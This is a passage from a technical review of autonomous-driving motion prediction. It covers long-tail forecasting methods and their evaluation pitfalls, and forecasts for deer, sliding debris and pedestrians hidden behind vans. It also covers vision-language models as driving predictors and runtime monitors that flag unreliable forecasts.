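Rao and colleagues tested AMD on nuScenes and ETH/UCY and defined the tail mainly as the samples with the largest final errors. They compared AMD with a version of the model without any of its added parts. The additions reduced the final error by 31% on the worst 1% of nuScenes samples, from 2.41 to 1.66 m, and by 30% on the 95% of samples outside the tail, from 0.23 to 0.16 m. They therefore made the predictor better in general and, in relative terms, hardly favoured rare cases.

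Some of the gain may also come from tuning. The error on the worst 1% ranged from 1.66 to 2.04 m, depending on the loss weights and how quickly one of the networks updates. Rao and colleagues chose the best combination, apparently on the same samples they used for the final result.

### SAML and a learned measure of rarity

The final error of a forecast is known only afterwards, so a car cannot use it to identify unusual scenes while driving. Rao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced SAML, which estimates rarity from the observed past alone, in *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving*. SAML measures changes in speed and heading, path curvature, irregular stop-and-go motion, the risk of collision with each neighbour and traffic density. A small network combines these into one number, the Tail Index.

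SAML then uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly from a few examples. It keeps a memory of typical feature vectors, one for each range of the Tail Index. Each training step first adjusts this memory to the current samples, then updates the rest of the network to make forecasts accurate after such an adjustment.

Another part guards against treating every scene as a familiar one. The network assigns the current scene a set of weights $g$ over the groups in memory, and SAML replaces them with

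$$g' = \lambda g + (1-\lambda)\,b, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(s-\rho)}}$$

Here $b$ favours the rare groups, $s$ is the scene's similarity to the closest group, $\rho$ is a learned threshold and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weights change around it. With $\gamma = 10$ and $\rho = 0.6$, a scene with a similarity of 0.4 gets $\lambda = 0.12$, so $b$ gets 88% of the weight. When Rao and colleagues removed this mechanism, the final error on SAML's worst 1% of nuScenes samples rose by 30.5%, more than for any other part they removed.

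The Tail Index itself has a weakness. Rao and colleagues want it to rise with the forecasting error, and their loss compares the two across each batch of $B$ samples:

$$L_{\text{TI}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left|\mathrm{TI}_{\text{sorted}}^{(i)} - \mathrm{ADE}_{\text{sorted}}^{(i)}\right|$$

As published, the formula sorts the errors and the index values separately. If two samples have errors of 1 and 5 m and the index rates them 5 and 1, both sorted lists are 1, 5 and the loss is zero, although the ranking is backwards. The loss makes the index values cover the same range as the errors but does not ensure that the right samples get the high values. Other parts of the training may still move the index toward the correct ranking, and a plot of index against error would show whether they do.

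SAML was also tested on two sets of highway recordings, NGSIM and HighD, but only the errors over all samples were reported. For predictions five seconds ahead, its error was 15% lower than the next-best method's on NGSIM and 23% lower on HighD.

### SAIL and repeated regrouping

SAIL keeps AMD's structure but uses all three of its measures of rarity (prediction error, collision risk and abruptness) during training. A small network takes these measures as input and determines how to alter each track. The predictor is also trained to estimate the three values, which makes it more likely to retain the relevant information.

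SAIL first trains for ten passes through the data without clusters, because early feature vectors are too unstable to group. It then sorts the samples into five clusters and re-sorts them every five passes. Within a cluster, it multiplies the pull between two samples by $(1-c)^\eta$, where $c$ is the similarity of their vectors and $\eta$ is a setting. With $\eta = 2$, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 gets a factor of 0.01 and a pair with 0.2 gets 0.64, so training concentrates on samples that do not yet fit their cluster. SAIL uses the contrastive parts and the altered tracks only during training, and it forecasts for 12 road users in 18 milliseconds.

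SAIL's final error on the worst 1% of nuScenes samples was 1.58 m. Removing or simplifying one part at a time raised this to between 1.72 and 2.10 m, and the extra estimation task mattered most. Rao and colleagues did not test a version with all of these parts removed, so SAIL's total improvement over its base model is unknown.

### Comparing the results

The first table gives final errors on nuScenes. TrACT and SAIL used a version of Trajectron++ to select the tail, which consists of the samples with the largest final errors.

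| Method | Forecast | Worst 1% (m) | Worst 3% (m) | Worst 5% (m) | All (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectron++ version used as baseline | 3 s | 4.43 | 3.03 | 2.41 | 0.32 |
| With Makansi and colleagues' loss | 3 s | 3.09 | 2.08 | 1.68 | 0.30 |
| TrACT | 3 s | 2.65 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 0.31 |
| AMD without its added parts | 2 s | 2.41 | 1.65 | 1.37 | 0.29 |
| AMD | 2 s | 1.66 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
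| SAIL | 2 s | 1.58 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

AMD and SAIL have much lower errors than TrACT, but over shorter forecasts. Zhang and colleagues describe TrACT's forecasts as six half-second steps, or three seconds, while the AMD and SAIL papers list TrACT's error beside their own results for two seconds. In SAIL's results by collision risk, the final error over all samples rises by about half between two and three seconds. If SAIL's error on the worst 1% rose by the same proportion, it would be about 2.4 m at three seconds, not much below TrACT's 2.65 m.

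The pedestrian results support this explanation. On ETH/UCY, where all three methods forecast 4.8 seconds ahead, their final errors on the worst 5% are almost identical, at 1.18 m for TrACT, 1.16 m for AMD and 1.17 m for SAIL. On the worst 1%, AMD and SAIL do better, with errors of 1.75 m and 1.69 m against 2.00 m for TrACT.

Even the baseline's error is uncertain. On the worst 1%, it was 4.43 m when Zhang and colleagues ran the baseline but 3.09 m in an earlier paper on a method called FEND, a difference Zhang and colleagues call a large discrepancy. The AMD and SAIL papers take the baseline's error from Zhang and colleagues but the error with Makansi and colleagues' loss, 2.85 m, from the FEND paper. This makes the loss appear to cut the error by 36%, whereas the reduction was 8% in the FEND paper's figures and 30% in Zhang and colleagues'.

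The choice of which samples count as the tail matters just as much. The same type of baseline has a final error of 1.02 m on the 1% of samples that are hardest for a Kalman filter, and 4.43 m on the 1% where the baseline itself does worst. A network can learn to forecast many of the turns that a Kalman filter misses by predicting a straight line, so the hardest samples differ between the two.

As in the GALTraj tests, choosing the tail samples by one model's errors favours every other model. Neither the TrACT paper nor the SAIL paper reports the obvious control of retraining the baseline from a different random start and scoring it on the same samples.

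The SAML and SAIL papers avoid this bias in another test by scoring each model on its own worst samples. The table gives final errors six seconds ahead, with five guesses. The group used the predictors MTR and Q-EANet for comparison.

| Method | Worst 1% (m) | Worst 3% (m) | Worst 5% (m) | All (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTR | 21.69 | 15.95 | 13.37 | 2.61 |
| Q-EANet | 18.78 | 13.76 | 11.49 | 2.45 |
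| AMD | 18.47 | 13.99 | 11.36 | 2.39 |
| SAIL | 17.21 | 12.88 | 10.72 | 2.42 |
| SAML | 14.72 | 11.50 | 9.41 | 2.34 |
| SAML trained on half the data | 19.33 | 14.07 | 11.52 | 2.56 |

AMD's advantage nearly disappears in this test. On the worst 1% it is less than 2% better than Q-EANet, and on the worst 3% it is slightly worse. SAML has the best result, 20% below AMD's. Rao and colleagues describe SAIL as the best, but their comparison leaves out SAML. Both papers report the same results for the older predictors, so they appear to use the same test.

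In SAML's worst 1% of cases, even the best of its five guesses ends almost 15 m from the true position, which is several car lengths. SAIL's worst-1% error is 1.58 m in one table and 17.21 m in the other, so a "worst 1%" result is hard to interpret without knowing the forecast length, the number of guesses and the rule for choosing the samples.

The results by risk and manoeuvre do not show whether AMD or SAIL is better. For the riskiest 1% of samples, the AMD paper reports a final error of 0.72 m six seconds ahead, lower than its overall error of 0.88 m. The SAIL paper reports 1.50 m for the riskiest 1%, with the same overall error. For abrupt manoeuvres, all 16 errors that the two papers report at four and six seconds agree to the centimetre. Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to match so closely, and the SAIL paper does not explain the match, so these figures are no evidence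 of a difference between the methods.

### What a better tail score means

The tails in these tests are mostly familiar road users moving in less common ways, such as cars that turn sharply, brake hard or change lanes abruptly, and pedestrians who weave through a crowd. None of the tests scores predictions of how animals or debris move. A lower error on the worst 1% is therefore good evidence that a predictor handles maneuvers like sharp turns better, but it is almost no evidence of how well the predictor handles obstacles such as deer or mattresses.

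Contrastive learning may not help much with a deer, because it relies on the model learning from similar hard cases together. Makansi and colleagues found that some hard samples stayed among the easy ones because no other hard sample resembled them, and the model still forecast them wrongly. A single deer in the training data would probably be left among the easy samples too. Their method also failed on a pedestrian who suddenly turned back, which a frightened animal might well do.

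People who step out from behind vans present another problem, because no training method can recover a past that the car did not observe. In some of SAIL's documented failures, a vehicle braked because of something hidden, and the model, which had no sign of the hazard, forecast nearly constant velocity. During training, SAIL creates shortened tracks that resemble those of a road user who has just appeared, but it uses them only for the contrastive losses. The part that produces forecasts always trains on the full track, so it is not trained directly on the shortened ones.

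Labelling mistakes are also a concern when a model's own error defines the tail. Suppose a labelled box jumps 5 m in the last frame because the software confused two cars. Every sensible forecast will then be about 5 m off. If 30 of 10,000 test samples have such labels, they could fill almost a third of the worst 1%. A model can reduce those errors only by learning the mistakes, and training that concentrates on the largest errors encourages it to do so. Such mistakes would probably also collect in the 4% of samples whose errors stayed large throughout TrACT's first round of training, so that group is a good place to look for bad labels before giving it extra weight.

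Defining the tail by abruptness has the same problem. Jerk depends on differences between four successive positions, which magnify small errors. With two labelled positions a second, as in nuScenes, an error of 0.3 m in a single position can change the calculated jerk by $3 \times 0.3 / 0.5^3 = 7.2$ m/s³. That is more than the 5 m/s³ limit Uber had set on braking in Tempe, so one badly placed box could make a steadily driven car count as an extreme case.

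Best-of-$K$ scoring may also make these methods look better than they are, since a lucky guess can reduce the error most where errors are large. SAIL's final error six seconds ahead, over all nuScenes samples, is 2.42 m when the best of five guesses is scored and 6.45 m when only the most probable guess is scored. The papers do not report the error of the most probable guess on the worst samples.

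A developer can check most of these points with little effort. The worst 1% of 10,000 test samples is 100 tracks, few enough to inspect by hand for bad labels. Retraining the baseline from a new random start shows how much of an improvement comes from the choice of samples. Retraining it without some of the easy data shows how much a more complicated method adds.

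## Forecasting animals, debris and people hidden from view

Better training can improve forecasts for a car that turns sharply, but most predictors still rely on the assumption that every moving object behaves like a road user, belongs to a known class and is already in view. A deer doesn't behave like a road user, a sliding crate doesn't belong to a known class, and a child behind a parked van isn't in view, so each needs a different kind of forecast.

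### Animals

One early approach extended an animal's recent motion. In *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta, Chand and Kavati (2020) detected cows and dogs in dashcam videos and took each animal's direction from five successive frames, which span less than a fifth of a second. The system sent a stop alert if an animal beside the lane was heading towards it. It flagged 84% of the cases in which an animal later entered the lane. The paper does not report how early the alerts came, so it is unclear how often a car could have stopped in time.

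For *FIR-based Future Trajectory Prediction in Nighttime Autonomous Driving* (2023), Rahimpour, Fallahinia and colleagues at Ford put a thermal camera, which records heat instead of light, in the grille of a pickup and drove through rural Michigan at night. They collected 26,127 images with 77,291 labelled boxes around deer. At 30 frames a second, the images amount to about 14.5 minutes of video.

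Their system first detects deer, then discards those whose pose, path and distance from the road suggest little risk. For each remaining deer, a neural network uses two seconds of observed motion to forecast the next second. It receives the past positions of the deer's bounding box, the movement of the pixels inside the box, and the whole image, which may show an obstacle in the deer's way. It also receives an estimate of how the camera will move, because the forecast is a position in the image and the car's motion shifts everything in it.

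| Version of the model | Average error | Final error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past positions only (baseline) | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Without pixel movement | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Without camera motion | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Without the whole image | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Full model | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The full model clearly beat the baseline, but part of that gain came from an estimate of the camera's motion, which the baseline lacked and which is unrelated to how deer move. Removing that estimate alone doubled the full model's average error, and removing the pixel movement raised the error even more. A deer's head and body may start to move before its bounding box has shifted far, and a predictor that uses only boxes misses this.

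These errors are normalised, so they do not show whether the forecast put the deer in the right lane. Rahimpour and colleagues did not compare the model with a constant-velocity forecast or report how many different deer they filmed. The average error rose from 0.13 at one second to 0.31 at two seconds and 0.41 at four. A car braking from 25 m/s (56 mph) at 7 m/s² needs 3.6 seconds to stop, so the more accurate one-second forecast would come too late for the car to stop.

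Later work has mostly focused on detecting animals. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025) covers finding deer and warning drivers, and *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* (2026) converts 514 ordinary animal photographs into artificial thermal images because labelled real ones are scarce. Nobody appears to have published a newer test of animal motion forecasts for cars.

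Biologists have better data on how animals behave. For *White-Tailed Deer Response to Vehicle Approach*, Blackwell, Seamans and DeVault (2014) drove a pickup at night towards deer standing on or near the roads of a NASA site in Ohio, at speeds from 20 to about 90 km/h. Over 63 approaches, the median distance at which deer fled was 69 m, but distances ranged from zero, in ten approaches, to 368 m. Deer crossed in front of the truck in 23 approaches (36.5%). Neither the truck's speed nor the distance at which the approach began explained when deer fled or whether they crossed. The distance to the nearest cover did not explain crossing either.

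A predictor given only those quantities could therefore do little better than assign every roadside deer about a one-in-three chance of crossing. That figure is rough, since 23 out of 63 is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 48%, but it is still useful to a planner because a one-in-three chance is more than enough reason to slow down. A predictor that forecasts a single path for such a deer with high confidence is probably overconfident.

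Waiting for the deer to move is risky. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car at 25 m/s needs about 52 m to stop. In 11 of the 63 approaches, the deer fled when the truck was less than 12 m away or did not flee at all. Detecting the deer early gives the car more time. On this open site, the team's thermal camera easily picked out deer up to about 800 m away. A car that detects a deer at that range travels only 50 m while observing it for two seconds.

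A gazelle's path can be hard to predict even after a long period of observation. *Why Do Goitered Gazelles Cross the Path of an Approaching Moving Object* (Blank, 2026) analysed 2,207 encounters on quiet desert tracks in Kazakhstan between 1981 and 1987. The gazelles fled in 79% of them and crossed in front of the approaching vehicle or person in 13%. Some first ran parallel to a car or motor scooter, occasionally for two or three minutes, and then cut across just ahead of it. Until such an animal turned, a straight-line forecast would have shown it staying beside the road.

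The odds that a gazelle crossed were 2.4 times as high when a car approached as when a bicycle or pedestrian did. Blank cannot separate the effect of speed from that of vehicle type, but the gazelles were evidently reacting to what approached them. Fail2Drive's scripted deer do not react this way. Animals' responses also vary with species, traffic noise and lighting, and *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025) suggests that self-driving cars may change them. A forecast for an animal should therefore depend on what the ego vehicle is about to do, and a recording of an animal's response to one car may not predict its response to another.

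### Debris

Like the ladder in the earlier example, a crate that falls off a truck slows down through friction. Suppose it slides at $v_0 = 25$ m/s, with a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.5. After $T$ seconds, and until it stops, it has travelled

$$s = v_0 T - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu g T^2$$

After three seconds the crate has travelled $75 - 22 = 53$ m, whereas a constant-velocity model forecasts 75 m. If the ego vehicle was following 40 m behind at the same initial speed and does not brake, the model forecasts that the gap will stay at 40 m, but it actually shrinks to 18 m. The crate stops after 5.1 seconds and 64 m. To stop behind it, the ego vehicle has to start braking at 7 m/s² within about 2.4 seconds.

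Updating the forecast with the crate's current, lower speed does not remove this error. Each new constant-velocity forecast still overshoots by 22 m over the next three seconds, as long as the crate has at least three seconds left to slide.

With the same range of friction coefficients as for the ladder, 0.3 to 0.8, the crate slides between 40 and 62 m in three seconds, and the planner can prepare for the shorter distance. The range has to be wider for other objects, because a loose wheel may keep rolling at almost its original speed and wind can push an empty box sideways.

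The software must represent the crate before it can apply any of this. Most labelled tracks have no suitable class for a crate, but it can still appear in the kind of occupancy grid that Wang and colleagues describe, because anything solid enough to return a laser pulse fills cells.

*Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (Asghar, Rummelhard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses lidar data to estimate the probability that each grid cell is free, filled by something static, filled by something moving, or unknown because the sensors cannot see it. The system also estimates a velocity for each cell. A neural network takes these grids for the past second, along with a grid of detected vehicles, and forecasts the next 2.5 seconds in half-second steps.

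For each step, the network produces a flow grid. In every cell $c$, this holds an arrow $f_\tau(c)$ pointing back to where the cell's contents were one step earlier. The forecast then copies occupancy along the arrows:

$$W_\tau(c) = W_{\tau-1}\big(c + f_\tau(c)\big)$$

With cells 0.25 m wide, an object moving at 25 m/s shifts by 50 cells per step. The arrows point backwards so that two future cells can share one origin. If a vehicle might turn or go straight, the grid can then show it in both places.

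The whole process takes 80 milliseconds. To test the model on objects without a class, Asghar and colleagues gave it class labels only for vehicles and measured how well it forecast moving pedestrians and cyclists. On average, it recovered 66% of the cells that moving vehicles would occupy, but only 18% for pedestrians and 17% for cyclists. Without the training terms that tie the flow to the occupancy, the figures for pedestrians and cyclists were 1.6% and 10.5%.

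They attribute the misses partly to size, because a pedestrian fills only a few grid cells. A brick or a length of exhaust pipe would fill fewer. The grid covers 60 by 60 m with the car in the middle, so it extends only 30 m ahead, a distance a car at 25 m/s covers in 1.2 seconds. Handling motorway debris would therefore require a longer grid.

Forecasting by flow also fills many cells that turn out to be empty. For vehicles, it raised the share of correctly forecast moving cells from 56% to 66%. But the overlap between forecast and reality, which false positives and misses both lower, fell from 0.47 to 0.27 (1 would be perfect). A planner that treated every filled cell as an obstacle would brake more often than necessary. The flow is also not limited to physically possible motion, and Asghar and colleagues note that it sometimes contains impossible movements.

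Predicting a velocity for each cell removes the need for a class but does not capture how that velocity will change. Moving the crate's cells forward at their current speed still gives 75 m. A network could learn that sliding objects slow down, but it would need recordings of them, and nuScenes, one of the two datasets in this study, has very few. It seems more promising to find the object with a grid and then apply a range of friction values to anything that has no class and is slowing down.

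Other grid-based work has improved perception. *LEGO-Motion* (2025) explains that grids suit irregular shapes but that forecasting in full 3D takes too much computation for real-time use, so many systems use a flat grid seen from above. In *UniOcc* (2025), adding flow to an existing model improved its three-second occupancy forecasts on both nuScenes and Waymo data. *SelectOccFlow* (2026) shows examples in fog, darkness and motion blur where its estimates outline movable objects more completely than rival methods do. None of these papers appears to report a score for sliding or tumbling debris.

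### People behind parked vehicles

A predictor cannot forecast a hidden child from a track, but it can work out where a child might be. It first traces lines from the car's sensors to find the areas that other objects block. It then places possible people in those areas and bounds their motion. A person at position $p_0$ who can move no faster than $u$ must, after $t$ seconds, be somewhere in the set

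$$R(t) = \{\,p : \lVert p - p_0 \rVert \le u\,t\,\}$$

Engineers use the term "reachable set" for all the positions a hidden person could reach within a given time. If a van hides a child 2 m from the self-driving car's path and the child can run at 3 m/s, the set touches the path after 0.67 seconds.

This leads to a speed limit. Let $d$ be the distance between the car's front and the crossing point when the person first comes into view, $t$ the car's reaction time and $a$ its braking deceleration. The car covers $vt$ before it brakes and $v^2/2a$ while braking, so it stops in time if

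$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

Solving for the speed gives

$$v \le a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t\right)$$

With $d = 6$ m, $t = 0.3$ s and $a = 7$ m/s², the limit is 7.3 m/s, or 16 mph. The Waymo car in Santa Monica was going slightly faster, at 17 mph, although nobody has published $d$ for that collision. The formula assumes that the brakes reach full force at once, so a real car would have to go slightly slower.

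| Distance at first sight | Speed limit |
| --- | --- |
| 3 m | 11 mph |
| 6 m | 16 mph |
| 10 m | 22 mph |
| 20 m | 33 mph |

The car can increase $d$ by changing its position in the lane. Suppose a child stands 1 m beyond the front of a parked van and 0.5 m in from its street side. A sensor at the car's front bumper, $w$ metres out from the van's side, first has a clear line of sight to the child at a distance of $1 + w/0.5$ metres. If $w = 1.5$ m, the distance is 4 m and the limit is 13 mph. Moving one metre further from the van raises the distance to 6 m and the limit to 16 mph.

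Even at that speed, the car is not safe against every possible timing, because the child may step out when it is already closer than 6 m. It can then no longer stop, and avoids the child only if its front passes first. If the child needs $T$ seconds to reach its path, the car is safe whatever the timing only when its stopping distance is no longer than the distance it covers in $T$:

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le v\,T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \le 2a\,(T - t)$$

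For the child who needs 0.67 seconds, the limit is 5.1 m/s, or about 11 mph. At 16 mph, a car roughly 4.9 to 6 m away can neither stop nor get past in time, and it could hit the child at up to about 9 mph.

### The price of caution

Such bounds quickly become impractical. If the child can run at 5 m/s instead of 3, the limit from the last formula drops from 11 mph to 3 mph. On a 500 m street lined with parked cars, even driving at 16 mph instead of 25 adds about 24 seconds. Drivers behind may not expect a car to slow down when no one is visible, and may overtake or brake late.

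Visible animals raise the same problem. A deer that stands 5 m from the lane and can accelerate at 5 m/s² could reach the lane in 1.4 seconds, which limits the car to about 35 mph. For a deer 2 m from the lane, the limit is 19 mph. Slowing that much for one deer is reasonable, but a car that treated every roadside bush as a possible deer would make little progress.

Early planners handled blocked views by assuming the worst case, such as an endless line of vehicles emerging at top speed. Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026), in *Don't double it*, point out that this assumption can cause deadlock in dense traffic and make the car dangerously unpredictable to others, so they train a network to estimate which hidden places are likely to be occupied.

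The MatchInformer model places candidate points every 1.5 m in areas hidden from the ego vehicle. For each point, it estimates the probability of a car, a pedestrian, a cyclist or no road user, and forecasts four seconds of motion. Part of the evidence comes from how other road users behave. For example, a car that slows sharply before a crosswalk may be yielding to someone the ego vehicle cannot see.

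An older model, SceneInformer, tended to mark a cluster of points around each hidden road user. At the settings that gave it high scores on the usual measures, fewer than 2% of the points it marked were actually occupied. MatchInformer matches each real road user to a single point during training, which discourages duplicates. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a score that is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. With position errors of up to 2 m allowed, MatchInformer scored between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on how much of the scene was blocked, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for SceneInformer.

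That improvement is real but far too small to let a car assume that a gap is empty. The average error of its best forecast was 0.78 to 0.88 m for hidden road users and 0.24 to 0.40 m for visible ones. These figures combine vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and some of the hidden road users had been in view a moment earlier, which makes them much easier to locate. In one published example, both models missed a car that had never been visible.

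Planners can also reduce the drawbacks of caution by choosing when to slow down. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulates a car approaching the crest of a hill that may hide a stationary vehicle, and compares three versions of one planner. The first considers only visible objects. The second adds a safety filter that checks each plan against possible hidden objects. The third slows down early enough that the filter never has to intervene. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn the reachable sets of hypothetical hidden vehicles into speed limits that change as more of the road becomes visible. Their planner computes a path for making progress and a fallback path at the same time, and they tested it in simulation and at real intersections.

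In *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024), the predictor adds possible hidden vehicles to its forecast, and the planner treats them like visible ones. In one simulation, the car almost stopped behind a stationary vehicle instead of pulling out into a lane it could not fully see. In another, a car whose forecast left out hidden vehicles crashed. These simulations show that the method can prevent a crash, but not how often it would make a car in ordinary traffic slow down for hidden vehicles that do not exist.

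### Vision-language models as predictors

A person who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow. Vision-language models may have learned the same association from large collections of images and text, even without a driving example of it. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes driving models built on them as particularly promising for rare and ambiguous scenes because of their broad knowledge of the world.

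So far, such models describe motion much better than they forecast it. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 20,000 difficult driving clips and gave several models camera images and questions about them. One task was to forecast an object's path over five seconds, and a forecast counted as a hit if its average error was at most 1 m. Without extra training, no model scored a hit, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 38 m on average. After training on the dataset, the best model answered 92.5% of the multiple-choice questions about motion correctly, but its forecasts were still off by 16 m and only 0.2% were hits.

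For comparison, constant-velocity forecasts were off by about 9 m over eight seconds in the robustness benchmark on Waymo data. The comparison is unfair to the language models, because they had only images while the constant-velocity forecasts started from accurate tracks. The comparison is still a strong reason not to use the models' written coordinates as forecasts.

General knowledge is more useful for planning the car's own path. Huang and colleagues trained a driving model with and without explanations of the scene, the right decision and the risks of the alternatives. With the explanations, its planning score rose from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100 and the average displacement error of its path fell from 1.94 to 1.56 m, and it did not have to generate text while driving. A version that wrote out its reasoning took 1,712 milliseconds per plan, compared with 202 for a similar model that did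 not, and scored slightly lower. A car travelling at 15 m/s would cover 26 m during the longer delay.

Other designs are faster, such as the model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which writes a short explanation before it plans. NVIDIA reports a total delay of 99 milliseconds. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of the model's six paths had an average error of 0.87 m over six seconds, about 12% less than a version trained without reasoning. Evidence from closed-loop simulation is more limited. In 75 scenarios, the rate of leaving the road fell from 17% to 11%, but the rate of close encounters with other road users fell only from 4% to 3%, with error margins of two to three points.

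The explanations can also be wrong. An early version of the model described an ordinary drive while the car was approaching construction barriers. When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for better explanations, their quality score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of explanations that matched the planned path fell from 62% to 53%, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the car will act on it. Adding a reward for consistency raised the share that matched to 85%.

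Linking the reasoning to particular objects may help. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled the objects that mattered for each decision in the WOD-E2E videos. Training on these labels improved the planned paths across eight models and cut delay by an average of 0.32 seconds per frame. *SteerVLA* (2026) illustrates why driving-specific training matters. A small general-purpose Gemini model could roughly describe an unusual construction scene but struggled to decide what the car should do next, while the paper's own model chose to steer around the site.

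### World knowledge or physical bounds

The argument for using general knowledge is that physical bounds do not depend on what an object is, or on the time and place. A plastic bag and a concrete block can fill the same grid cells, but braking hard for the bag on a motorway may cause a crash. The bound for a gap between parked cars is also the same at midnight as it is outside a school at drop-off time. A model that recognises the bag, the school or a deer warning sign could let the car drive faster where that is safe and slower where it is not.

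Bounds need no examples of the obstacle, and an engineer can check every assumption behind them. A limit that assumes a child runs at no more than 3 m/s clearly fails for a faster child, but nobody can list the situations in which a vision-language model will overlook a barrier. Bounds are also better suited to the last second before a collision, when a vision-language model has no time to write out its reasoning.

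A language model and a fast check based on bounds can work together, because much of the useful knowledge changes slowly. A car that takes two seconds to recognise a school zone can still slow down well before the first parked van, and the fast check can then handle whatever steps out. It is difficult to decide whether the language model should only tighten the bounds or also be allowed to relax them. If it can only tighten them, a falsely reported hazard just delays the car, but the car still brakes for a plastic bag. Allowing it to relax them lets the car drive over the bag, but the car might also drive into a concrete block that the model has mistaken for a bag.

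## Detecting during driving that a forecast is unreliable

A car drives slowly if it always plans with physical bounds on where a child or a deer could go. A runtime monitor could limit the use of these bounds to when they are needed. It checks during driving whether the forecasts are reliable enough for planning, and switches the car to more cautious behaviour when they are not. Published monitors detect lasting failures fairly well but are much less reliable when a person steps out suddenly. At the error rates reported so far, most of their alarms on real roads would be false.

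### Why a wrong forecast can look confident

A predictor learns its forecasts and their probabilities from the same recordings. If nearly every vehicle that crept out of a driveway in training went on to pull out, the predictor will give "pulls out" a high probability for anything that resembles those cases, even superficially. The probabilities of its candidate futures must also add up to one, and no candidate represents a situation unlike anything in training.

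Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, measured this with an ensemble, which is a set of models trained on the same data from different random starts. Their five models estimated whether a road user would go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. Entropy $H$ measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over these options, and the entropy of the averaged forecast splits into two parts:

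$$H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k) + \text{disagreement}$$

Suppose one of two models gives 95% to "straight" and 5% to "left", and the other gives the reverse. The averaged forecast is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each model's own forecast has an entropy of 0.20, so the remaining 0.49 comes from disagreement between the models. If both models had said 50/50, the total entropy would be the same but the disagreement would be zero.

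The models were less accurate at an unfamiliar intersection in Bulgaria than at the one in China where they had trained. Yet the average entropy of the individual models fell from 0.250 to 0.199, meaning they were more confident on average. Total entropy also fell, from 0.318 to 0.299. Only the disagreement between the models rose, from 0.068 to 0.100.

Developers can set error margins from past drives instead of relying on the model's own probabilities. A standard method, conformal prediction, finds the error that 90% of earlier forecasts stayed within and uses it as the margin for new ones. New forecasts will stay within that margin 90% of the time only if the new driving resembles the old. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests such margins on nuScenes data, using forecasts that assume constant velocity. Margins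 from straight driving covered only 66.9% of turning cases. Moving from Boston to Singapore barely changed coverage, which suggests that unfamiliar motion matters more for this baseline than an unfamiliar place.

Checking the camera images for unfamiliar content would not catch all of these failures. The towed pickup in Phoenix looked like an ordinary vehicle but moved in an odd direction. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that the number of road users, their speeds and the local map hardly changed when forecast errors jumped from low to high. This evidence is indirect, since they plotted map snapshots and not camera images, but it fits the Phoenix case. An image check can also raise an alarm when the forecasts are fine, for example when fresh snow changes how a street looks but everyone drives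 as usual.

### Signals a monitor can use

| Signal | Extra computing | Available with the first forecast | Typical miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement among models | One run per model | Yes | All the models make the same mistake |
| Estimated density of the input | Small | Yes | The network represents an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one |
| Learned uncertainty | Small | Yes | The input is unlike anything used to train the estimate |
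| Recent forecast errors | Very small | No | The event is over before the errors arrive |

Researchers usually evaluate these signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

Disagreement is the most intuitive signal, but its results are mixed. It rose at the unfamiliar intersection, but at the familiar one it identified individual mistakes less accurately than total entropy, with an AUROC of 86% against 91%. How well a signal works also depends on the predictor. Shao and colleagues calculated how much the average error would fall if a car discarded its most uncertain forecasts first. Ranking forecasts by the spread of their candidate paths achieved 78% of the reduction possible with a perfect detector for an ensemble of Trajectron++ models, but only 27% for PGP, a predictor that samples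 its paths at random and then clusters them.

A density estimate measures how close the current input is to the training data, usually using the network's feature vectors. It would trigger an alarm for a horse-drawn carriage moving steadily, although the carriage's motion is easy to forecast. Failing to flag a case that is hard to forecast is more dangerous. Makansi and colleagues found hard samples whose feature vectors lay among those of easy ones, and a density estimate would treat these as normal.

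With learned uncertainty, the network estimates how much evidence it has. In evidential learning, it outputs a number $\alpha_z \ge 1$ for each of $Z$ options, and the uncertainty is $Z / \sum_z \alpha_z$. With four options and no evidence, every $\alpha_z$ is 1, so the uncertainty is 1. With 36 units of evidence for "straight", the uncertainty falls to $4/40 = 0.1$. In Shao and colleagues' test, a single model using this method matched the ensemble's AUROC, but the predictor became less accurate.

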